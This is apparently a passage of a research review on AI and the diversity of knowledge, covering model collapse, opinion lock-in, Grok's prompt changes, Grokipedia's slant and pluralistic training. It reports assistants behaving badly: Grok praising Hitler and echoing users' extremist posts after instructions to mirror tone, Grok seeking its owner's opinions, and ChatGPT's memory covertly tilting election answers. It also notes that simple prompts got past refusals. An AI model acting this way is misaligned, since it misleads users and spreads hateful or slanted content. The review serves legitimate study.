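A language model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare material and accumulate errors, which is called model collapse. Hodel and West tested whether several models resist it better than one. They gave about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to one small model, or split the same text randomly among 2, 4 or 16 copies of it. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote continuations of passages from it. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it equally among the copies as training text for the next round, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured perplexity (lower is better) on real Wikipedia text held out from training.

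The single model did best at first because it had learned from all the text, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The 16 copies started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, four copies did best in both model families tested. Adding more copies eventually hurts because each one has less text to learn from. The best number of copies grew with the number of rounds, and it rose from 4 to 16 with models nearly three times as large. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real Wikipedia text in each round barely changed that number.

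Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text it wrote itself, while a model trained on a different slice may learn something from the same text. Dividing the text also makes each copy train on less of it, which helps once its quality has dropped, so the main experiment can't separate the two effects. Their additional tests do suggest that differences between models matter. Two copies trained on different slices did better than two trained on the same slice, and adding additional models that were similar did not prevent the decline.

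The experiment measured how well models predict Wikipedia, not what opinions they express. The slices were random, so the copies differed in training data, but there was no reason to expect their outlooks to differ. The result supports the narrow claim that several models preserve more than one does if each has learned something the others haven't. Models from companies that all train on versions of Common Crawl are more like the two copies that shared a slice.

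### When the easy answer crowds out the rest

Hodel and West left people out of the process, but Peterson (2024) focuses on them in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is worth finding. By this definition, a society has lost the contents of an archive if nobody thinks it is worth visiting.

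Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 learners choose whether to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw a cheaper one from an AI, or do nothing. The AI samples only from the middle, by default within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. Public knowledge is the curve inferred from the latest 100 samples. Learners earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the true curve, so they have a reason to explore the edges if they notice that others neglect them. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over and searches only within existing public knowledge, which it treats as the full range of what exists.

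Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI cost as much as full research, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. Without new generations, rarer ideas became less represented in public knowledge, but the problem did not keep getting worse. The damage was smaller when learners quickly noticed which samples were useful. An AI that left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average did little harm.

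The simulation assumes that AI gives people the middle of the curve, and Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. It therefore shows what would happen if assistants left out unusual ideas, not whether they do. It also contains only one AI. Adding a rival would help if it covered some of the ideas the first one left out, but would change nothing if it left out the same ones.

Narrowing can also happen without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes her own article about them. The paper warns that assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means looking up documents before answering, may later retrieve such articles as if they were outside evidence. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag them, because a person wrote the words. Writers who rely on Google's top results already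 cause something similar, but AI makes it much cheaper to fill the web with derivative articles.

Another model of collapse, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, concerns people's effort rather than the content of AI's answers. In this model, people who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge, and an assistant that gives them good advice removes their reason to do that work. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which summarizes this research, explains that moderately accurate AI can do more good than harm, while very accurate AI can do more harm than good. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, people's reasons to learn fall with it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the original paper does not measure, and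 on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. If the model is right, competition offers no protection, because five excellent assistants discourage effort at least as much as one.

### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

Peterson's learners go wrong because they see too little evidence, whereas *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes people who count the same evidence twice. Users tell an assistant what they think, developers train it on what users say, and the assistant repeats those opinions to users, who mistake them for independent confirmation.

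In the formal model, a group tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the right dose of a drug. In every round, each person takes a measurement with some random error, then combines her own results with the AI's estimate, giving more weight to whichever has higher confidence. The AI combines its own measurements with all the users' estimates. The AI multiplies each user's confidence by a trust factor λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's confidence by a trust factor λ₂. A factor of 1 leaves the other's confidence unchanged, and a factor of 0.1 reduces it to a tenth.

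Suppose there are H users and the AI gains one unit of confidence. Each user picks up λ₂ units of it, and the AI then learns λ₁λ₂ units back from each user. In total, the original unit returns as:

g = H × λ₁ × λ₂

If g is below 1, old evidence loses weight each time it circulates, and the group reaches the right answer as new measurements arrive. If g is above 1, old evidence gains weight instead, and errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is then certain to settle on a wrong value and grow ever more confident in it. With 100 users, this happens whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

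That proof covers a single AI, but the paper also contains a more general theorem about any network of people and advisers. The table applies this theorem to competing assistants, for 100 users and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.2.

| Arrangement | g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant learns from all 100 users | 100 × 0.04 = 4 | Lock-in |
| Five assistants have 20 users each, and each learns only from its own users | 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 | The truth |
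| Five assistants have 20 users each, and each learns from all 100 people | 5 × 20 × 0.04 = 4 | Lock-in |
| All 100 people use all five assistants, and each assistant learns from everyone | 5 × 100 × 0.04 = 20 | Lock-in |

Competition prevents lock-in here only if the assistants learn from separate groups of people. If they all learn from everyone, five assistants create the same risk of lock-in as one. A person who consults all five, and trusts each as much as she would trust a single assistant, makes the problem worse by counting the same opinions five times. If she divides that trust among them, g falls back to 4.

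Real groups may be less prone to lock-in than this suggests. Qiu's team point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so having many users doesn't automatically push g above 1. They add that fact-checking and knowledge that AI gains from sources other than people also work against lock-in.

Their evidence beyond the mathematics is preliminary. They used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people and the expert those people consulted on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Opinions on every topic gathered near one end of the scale during the simulations. But the same small model simulated everyone, and the simulated people received no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

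Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. After the operators switched to a new version of a model, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall faster or rise more slowly. Over the whole year, though, that variety fell among GPT-4's users and rose among GPT-3.5's. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occur. What people type to a chatbot also may not reflect what they believe.

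### Disagreement that lasts long enough

Even without AI, a group of careful people can lose a correct idea if they all see the same misleading evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that is in fact better. Each tests the treatment she thinks is more likely to be superior. Researchers C and D favor the new treatment, so they test it, and both get a discouraging result. The probability of such a result is 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The table shows how likely each researcher thinks it is that the new treatment is better.

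| Researcher | At the start | Knowing only her own results | Knowing everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and nobody tests the new treatment again. Work on the old treatment yields no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of this is 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If they keep their results to themselves, D carries on testing and will probably find out that the new treatment is better. Separate records keep the better option in use for longer, as with Hedden and Raghavan's doctors, described earlier. In Zollman's simulations of small groups, researchers who heard from only two neighbours reached the truth more often, but much more slowly, than researchers who heard from everyone.

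*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limited communication helps only on hard problems. Zollman had assumed success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent for the two treatments. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of limited communication disappeared once the better treatment worked 52.5 per cent of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The sparsely connected group was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

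Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that hiding good data is a poor remedy. They would let researchers share everything and rely on some being stubborn or curious enough to keep testing the less promising theory. But every model they examined supported Zollman's finding that a group needs some disagreement for a time. Protecting disagreement too much also does harm. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme beliefs can preserve disagreement, but that a group with both never converges on the truth. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that methods of creating diversity can delay agreement on a successful theory.

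Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different argument for diversity in 2004. They simulated solvers who searched for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a ring. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 9, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher number. When one got stuck, the next in the group continued from there. Groups chosen at random did better than groups of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers had similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places.

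The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's accompanying theorem builds the result into its assumptions, because its group of best solvers amounts to copies of one solver. Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that expert groups could outperform diverse groups when the model's numbers were less random, so that skill on one problem carried over to similar ones. Pöyhönen (2017, *Value of cognitive diversity in science*) found in a related model that diversity helped only when problems were difficult enough.

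Hong and Page's solvers could also see at once which of two numbers was higher. Users of assistants often lack such a test, as the study of 15 models and Colombian law showed. Diverse solvers are therefore most useful in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, and least useful on questions of value.

### What each kind of diversity protects against

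*Independent errors* protect people by making it less likely that every source repeats the same false claim. Tests by Hossain and colleagues showed that today's assistants provide some of this protection, but less than you would expect from their number.

Agreement on settled facts is good, and it is compatible with independent errors. Two sources that err independently and are each right 99 per cent of the time will agree on about 98 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Assistants can all give the accepted dose of a drug today and still leave that answer open to revision, provided that at least one would report a careful trial that contradicted it. Tests of shared errors measure only today's answers, so they can't show how quickly assistants would start reporting such a trial.

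*Differing value judgements* protect people from having one set of priorities presented as the only reasonable one. They can show a voter that her assistant's advice on rent caps depends on how much weight it gives to existing tenants' security, though they can't reveal factual errors. The evidence that assistants differ in this way is mixed. They differ far more on dilemmas than on political questionnaires, and only Grok is a regular outlier.

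*The survival of minority positions* protects against losing an idea that later turns out to be right, like the new treatment in Zollman's example. The idea doesn't need many supporters, but someone has to keep testing it. Assistants offer few minority positions by default, as their reliance on Euclid's proof illustrates, though they can usually supply more if asked.

Most minority positions are wrong, however, and some are propaganda. A chatbot that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist made the answers more diverse without helping anyone. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Holman and Bruner in which well-connected groups did better when some members only wanted to sway the others. So although separation can protect a good idea from bad luck, it can also leave people exposed to someone who wants to mislead them. A minority position helps people revise their beliefs if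 it comes with reasons and evidence that they can check.

*Different framings* help people consider a wider range of questions. If every assistant treats rent caps as a question about housing supply, users may argue about the size of the effect and never ask who should own the housing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes this as agenda-setting, in which the knowledge people can easily reach influences which issues they think matter. The paper is concerned less with the similarity of answers than with a few companies deciding which knowledge spreads as a result. The tests of open-ended answers suggest that assistants offer few different framings, but settling this would require comparing the considerations they raise on policy questions.

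*The user's power to switch or steer* protects her from being stuck with one assistant's default answer. Today's market supplies this kind of diversity best, since assistants will usually argue either side on request and most American users have tried several. But it helps only people who suspect that something is missing, and few seem to check one assistant against another. Users can also steer an assistant towards what they already believe. Qiu and colleagues note that tailoring an assistant to each user replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

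### One balanced assistant or several independent ones

Because people rarely use these powers, one assistant that sets out several views may serve them better than several that each take a side. Suppose five assistants each argue for a different position on rent caps, and a typical user consults a second assistant on about one question in ten. She sees an average of 1.1 positions per question. If she uses a single assistant that presents three positions fairly, she sees three every time, without first having to suspect that an answer left something out. She can also compare the arguments in one place. Given the evidence about how people use assistants, this is a strong objection to relying on competition.

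A balanced assistant that presents three positions is still a single point of control. Its owner, or a government with power over its owner, can remove one of the positions from everyone's answers at once, and users who still see two would have little reason to notice. If independent companies offer the same range, the missing position remains available elsewhere, and the difference between the answers may alert journalists or researchers. Independent control therefore protects against deliberate manipulation in a way that a single balanced assistant can't.

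Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how an owner or a state could make such a change. Filtering the pretraining text has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later. But it requires training a new model from scratch, which few organisations can afford. Post-training costs less and its effects last, although others can sometimes undo them. Editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation, costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately.

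Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private owner is Grok. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. After one instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The episode supports both sides of the argument. Musk could quickly change what Grok told all its users, but people who disliked the result could switch to another assistant.

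Having several AI companies does less to preserve a position when one government can pressure them all. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of dropping a particular position in the next decade. The chance that all five drop it is then 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a government makes all of them drop it, the total is just over 5 per cent, and adding more companies under the same government hardly lowers it. Only companies beyond that government's reach, or models that people can download and run themselves, would lower it much.

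Control of today's leading AI assistants is somewhat independent, since rival companies make them and between them answer to at least two governments. Ball and Hackemann worry that this independence may be shrinking, noting that the American government is pressing companies to change their models, as China's already does by law. Tuning a model separately for each country is expensive, so a company may apply the strictest government's rules to all its users. A government can also influence companies it doesn't control by shaping the text they train on. Chinese censorship appears to have affected Western models' answers in Chinese this way.

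Ball and Hackemann also consider the view that the danger is exaggerated. On this view, a government that wants to censor AI can ban a foreign assistant instead of altering it, and in democracies, courts and constitutions limit what governments can demand. Ball and Hackemann reply that such limits work only where the rule of law is strong, and that in the United States the First Amendment may protect a company that slants its own assistant. They conclude that no single model is likely to be neutral and, like LeCun, compare the remedy to a varied press.

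Assistants can be independently controlled and still each present several views. For example, several companies could each offer an assistant that sets out the same three positions on rent caps. Similarity tests would show that the assistants were nearly identical, and a user would usually gain little from consulting a second one. But if the owner of the first assistant removed a position, a second assistant would become much more useful because it would still present that position.

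## Can models be made to differ?

Grok is the clearest attempt by a leading developer to offer a viewpoint that its rivals don't. xAI says Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The stated aim is accuracy rather than conservatism, but Musk and many of Grok's fans have complained when its answers seemed too "woke". Musk blames the training text, and wrote in a July 2025 post quoted by Maginative that the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing writing because "the right doesn't write very much". Ceron and colleagues found about two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining sets, which supports his claim about the proportions.

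### Changing Grok's instructions

xAI's quickest way of changing Grok's answers is to edit the system prompt. VentureBeat reported that an early version of Grok 3 had instructions to avoid sources unflattering to Musk and Donald Trump. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes two later changes. In about May 2025 the prompt warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

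The New York Times measured the effect by replaying old versions of the prompt and asking Grok 41 political questions under each. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The table shows some of the changes that The Decoder and WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) report.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
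|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | No answer without "neutral statistics" | The left |
| How many genders are there? | Potentially infinite | Two |

The first answer changed after Musk had promised to "fix that by morning".

Grok also failed badly twice in 2025. In May an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt without approval, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, as described earlier. xAI apologised and blamed "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to users' extremist posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

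xAI's fuller explanation, reproduced on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, names the instructions responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. Together they led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The July failure was therefore partly a failure of tailoring, because Grok was agreeing with the people around it. Willison also noticed that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts that xAI published, so outsiders could not have spotted it in advance.

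Grok picked up its owner's views without any known instruction to do so. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, so it looked for its maker's. The company then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

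### How deep does the difference go?

The July instructions moved Grok's answers in both directions. By 11 July, more than half of its answers to the Times's questions had shifted right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had shifted left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (New York Times, quoted in FlowingData 2025). The version that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions, gave much more neutral answers in the Times's tests, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

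Manny Rayner, a researcher at the University of South Australia, also found little difference between models, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*. Rayner gave Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model five pairs of opposing statements, such as one claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old and another that it is about 4.5 billion. For each statement, a model had to argue that it was true, argue that it was false, or decline. All five agreed on nine of the ten statements, and Grok argued that climate change is real and that Trump is a "chronic liar". They split only over whether life is likely to arise quickly on Earth-like planets, a question scientists haven't settled.

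This result reveals more about how models handle facts than about their viewpoints. Most of the statements had answers that evidence can settle, and each model was prompted to be "evidence-focused", so users should have wanted the models to agree. Rayner's test did not cover migration or gender, where Grok differed most from its rivals in the Swedish study.

An October 2026 study found a much larger difference. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races and forbade them to hedge. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 per cent. Parikh queried the models through their APIs. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same request, although he said simple prompts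 could get around this.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 races with web search switched off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three. Its Republican lean had come from the web pages it found, including a Christian conservative voter guide that appeared in 39 per cent of its answers. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes and crime, and GPT more for healthcare and abortion.

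UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* adds that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could not see or remove, so hidden instructions may have guided the searches. Thirty races is also a small sample. But the Times's test and Parikh's both indicate that much of Grok's distinctiveness comes from instructions and sources that its maker can change quickly.

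### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok and presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Its articles are public, so researchers can compare them line by line with Wikipedia's, which they can't do with private conversations.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article on a scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. They rated 39 per cent of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7 per cent of the Wikipedia ones. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral, including Grok, which rated 66 per cent of its own encyclopedia's articles neutral and 70 per cent of Wikipedia's.

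The researchers then compared the ratings with political scientists' scores for each politician's party. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia leaned mildly the other way on gay rights and immigration. Party ideology explained 22 per cent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 per cent in Wikipedia's.

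The judges differed in strictness, with DeepSeek rating 87 per cent of all articles neutral and Claude only 25 per cent. Nobody has checked their ratings against human ones. Their definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, but it does not seem to have decided the result, since 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same when the researchers repeated 100 pairs without it.

Koch and Posztos (2026) studied the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first minus the average of the second. In their example, both encyclopedias report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, but Grokipedia begins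 the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of support for conservatives close to 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and close to 1 for Grokipedia's, though the sentences also differ in other wording.

Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans but only 53 per cent of Democrats. To find out why, Koch and Posztos used the voting records of the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, which place each one on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The difference in lean between the two encyclopedias follows a straight line:

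shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

Grokipedia shifts a Republican at 0.5 to the right by 0.18 and a Democrat at −0.5 to the left by 0.05. The shift is zero at about −0.3, and Democrats fall on both sides of that point, so about half of them move each way. Grokipedia therefore makes liberals sound more liberal and conservatives more conservative, with a smaller tilt to the right overall.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish articles that take a side from articles that merely describe a politician with strong views. They also don't know whether other models would write biographies the same way.

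Grokipedia gives readers a second account of the same people, and someone who reads both encyclopedias can notice where they differ. Its influence on rival assistants is less welcome, because a user of one company's assistant may get another company's account. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

### The owner and the market

Economists distinguish slant that readers demand from slant that an owner imposes. Grok has some of each. The business version, which xAI sells to customers with little interest in its politics, was neutral, while the version on X, Musk's own platform, moved right, sometimes after Musk had complained in public. This suggests that the market pushed Grok towards its rivals and Musk pushed it away from them. However, some users on X had asked for the same changes, so demand probably contributed to the shift.

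Owning the company makes such changes easy. SpaceX now owns xAI, and according to SpaceX's prospectus (*S-1/A*), one shareholder has enough votes to elect most of the board. Other shareholders who dislike Grok's politics therefore can't outvote him. Grokipedia is just as easy to change because it has a single author. Vlahos and colleagues found that the average length of the articles they studied fell from about 15,500 words in its first version to 6,500 in its second. Wikipedia's volunteers would need years of argument to make a similar change.

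The evidence for more targeted interference is weaker. Koch and Posztos compared Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 with Republicans in similarly contested races. Both groups' biographies had shifted right by almost the same amount (0.172 and 0.156, not a significant difference). Musk may have given Grok a general outlook without using it to help particular candidates.

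Markets restrain an owner mainly through publicity. xAI withdrew the worst instructions within days of the July posts, after outsiders had noticed them. A company's published prompt may be incomplete, so outsiders also need ways to detect changes from the model's answers alone. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes such a method and tests it on a version of Grok 4's published prompt that the researchers rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method appeared to work on this longer prompt as well as on short artificial ones, but they tried only one such rewrite.

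An owner and a government can also push in the same direction. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* notes that the Trump administration has used federal buying power to move AI models away from "woke" ideology, while Musk has shaped Grok in his own image. If other companies change their models to keep government contracts, Grok would become less distinctive even if it stayed the same.

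### National and community models

LeCun's Project Tapestry would spread control among many institutions. French Tech Journal describes it as a federated-learning scheme, in which each partner trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A national library could therefore help train the model on its archive without handing the archive over. A coordinator combines the partners' changes into a shared model and sends it out again.

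This could add material to the shared model that Common Crawl lacks. But every partner starts from the same base model, so any variety in viewpoint has to come from fine-tuning.

Asked when Tapestry would arrive, LeCun pointed to three national efforts that he said were already live:

- Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights, and included text in more than 1,000 languages.
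- K2, from a university in the United Arab Emirates. The first K2 Think, released in the same month, used Alibaba's Qwen as its base.
- BharatGen, a government-funded Indian consortium led by IIT Bombay, which concentrates on Indian languages.

K2 Think shows that a national label doesn't guarantee an independent origin. The developers of Singapore's SEA-LION models likewise built some versions on Google's Gemma and others on Qwen. Such a model can handle local languages much better than its parent while keeping many of the parent's opinions.

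Researchers know little about whether these models answer contested questions differently. Apertus's developers wrote a charter based on Swiss civic values, such as consensus and neutrality, and used it to train the model's answers on controversial subjects. Their procedure is different from Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but those companies also train for neutrality. Buyl's team found that Teuken, the German model, was an outlier in French and Spanish, but Barmettler found that a developer's country did not predict its model's answers to Swiss policy questions. A fair test would ask Apertus and an American model about issues that are debated differently in Switzerland and the United States, such as direct democracy or rent law.

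National models also cost a great deal and usually perform worse than the leading assistants, so people may not use them even if they differ. A government that pays for a model may expect it not to criticize that government, so a model from the Emirates would add a new viewpoint on many subjects, but probably not on the country's rulers.

### Cheap fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an existing model can change its politics and costs much less than building a national model. In early 2023 David Rozado fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on about 5,000 examples and called the result RightWingGPT. It gave conservative answers on political orientation tests, and he put the computing cost at under $300. He later made a left-leaning version and a "depolarizing" one, which was meant to give answers that both sides could accept.

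Chen and colleagues, in *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), found that a small number of slanted examples could shift a model's ideology, and that the shift spread from one topic to unrelated ones. A developer can therefore give a model a coherent outlook without writing examples for every issue, but training meant to change only its answers on gun control may also change its answers on immigration.

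Products have not always matched these experimental results. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its assistant, Arya, "with Christian values and conservative principles". The Washington Post asked Arya and five other models political questions in June 2026 and had a reporter classify the answers. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Arya made only left-leaning arguments in 50 per cent of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 3 per cent, and both in 47 per cent. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 40, 33 and 27 per cent. Each answer had to fit in 30 words, which left little room to present both sides.

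The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok learned from the same text as its rivals, or from their outputs. Dolan reports another explanation from Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart, who argues that training a model to be honest, harmless and fair inevitably moves it towards progressive positions. On his account, a developer would struggle to keep a model "not woke" while aligning it in the usual way. Rozado's experiments show that the move is technically easy to reverse, but not that a reversed model remains as careful or accurate as the original, which Hagendorff's argument puts in doubt.

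Fine-tuning may also change a model's conclusions more than its knowledge. Lerner and Yvon found that models predicted the manifestos of radical-right parties poorly. A model with similar gaps in its knowledge, tuned on a few thousand examples, might reject rent caps as firmly as a libertarian would but still explain the libertarian case only thinly. To test this, readers who hold the view would need to judge the model's arguments as well as its conclusions.

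### Several viewpoints inside one model

Developers can also try to make a single model more pluralist. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralist. The table applies them to an imagined city where 50 per cent of people want to build more homes, 30 per cent want rent caps and 20 per cent want subsidies for tenants.

| Form | What the model does | What one user sees in one answer |
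|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable positions | All three |
| Steerable | Adopts a view or perspective on request | The view she asked for |
| Distributional | Gives each view as often as the population holds it | One view, which is subsidies one time in five |

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public regards as acceptable. It suits people who use one assistant and don't ask for alternatives. But somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and they could exclude an idea that later turns out to be right or give equal time to the claim that the Earth is flat.

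Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), asked more than 1,200 Americans whether models' answers represented their views, rather than judging this themselves. They measured the share of distinct viewpoints each model covered. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means every viewpoint was represented. Current assistants therefore leave out most of the positions people hold, even where they sound balanced. Longer answers could cover more, but many users would stop reading.

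*Steerable pluralism* already exists to a large extent, since the models in the Swedish study argued whichever side a user requested. This helps a columnist who wants the best case against her own position. But it can also reflect users' own opinions back to them, and a model may adapt to a user without being asked.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy looked for this kind of tailoring just before the 2026 US midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). In the study, 160 people in five states sent the same election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer on a seven-point scale from pro-Democratic to pro-Republican, and were not told which answers had used memory.

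With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. They were at least a point closer to that party in 19 per cent of cases and at least a point further away in 14 per cent. The shift for Republicans alone was not statistically significant. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers about voting, so the slant came from emphasis. For example, memory made answers to Democratic users less likely to name the Republican candidate first, with the share falling from 56 to 48 per cent.

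These results are preliminary and concern one assistant. An effect this size would not trap anyone in an echo chamber by itself, but the users had not asked for political tailoring and could not see it happening.

*Distributional pluralism* preserves the mix of opinion in society. In the imagined city, a model with this property would give all three positions across its answers, but a user who asked once would see only one. If she asked three times, she would have a 49 per cent chance of seeing the case for subsidies at least once (1 − 0.8³). This property is useful to researchers who simulate surveys, but it can be harmful in an adviser. If a tenth of the population believed that vaccines cause autism, a tenth of parents who asked would get that answer. Someone must also choose which population the model matches, because a model that matched American opinion would misrepresent opinion in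 Kenya.

Sorensen and colleagues found that base models often came closer to the spread of human survey answers than the post-trained models built from them. Ordinary post-training therefore works against distributional pluralism, as one would expect from the arithmetic of reward training.

### Training that keeps the spread

Slocum and colleagues designed a remedy for the narrowing that they had diagnosed. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model combines two things, how unlikely the starting model would find the new answers and how concentrated the new answers are. Their method gives each its own weight:

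average reward + a × H(new) − b × CE(new, start)

H is entropy, which is high when answers are spread out. CE is cross-entropy, which is high when the new model gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. If a and b are equal, this is the ordinary method. If they differ, the optimum becomes:

new(y) = start(y)^(b/a) × exp(R(y)/a) / Z

In the earlier example about high rents, ordinary training with b at 0.1 raised the first answer's share from 50 to 92 per cent. Keeping b at 0.1 but raising a to 0.5 gives the three answers shares of 50.5, 30.6 and 18.9 per cent, almost the same as the original 50, 30 and 20.

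This spread can also make errors more common. Suppose the starting model also gave a fourth answer one time in a thousand, and the reward model scored it 0.6, the same as subsidies. The new formula raises its share to about 6 per cent. The increase is welcome if the answer is a neglected policy, but dangerous if it is an invented fact that the reward model should have scored lower. Slocum's team reported that their models solved more hard problems when allowed several attempts and represented a wider range of views. These gains were in small open models, not the assistants most people use.

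A later method trains models on questions that have a range of valid answers. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys of human preferences, and trained models to match the spread of answers in each. The tuned models often covered more of the valid answers than both the base models and the ordinary finished versions. They also adapted better to examples of a particular person's or group's views. However, these tasks have known answer distributions, and nobody has a trusted distribution of opinion for most questions users ask.

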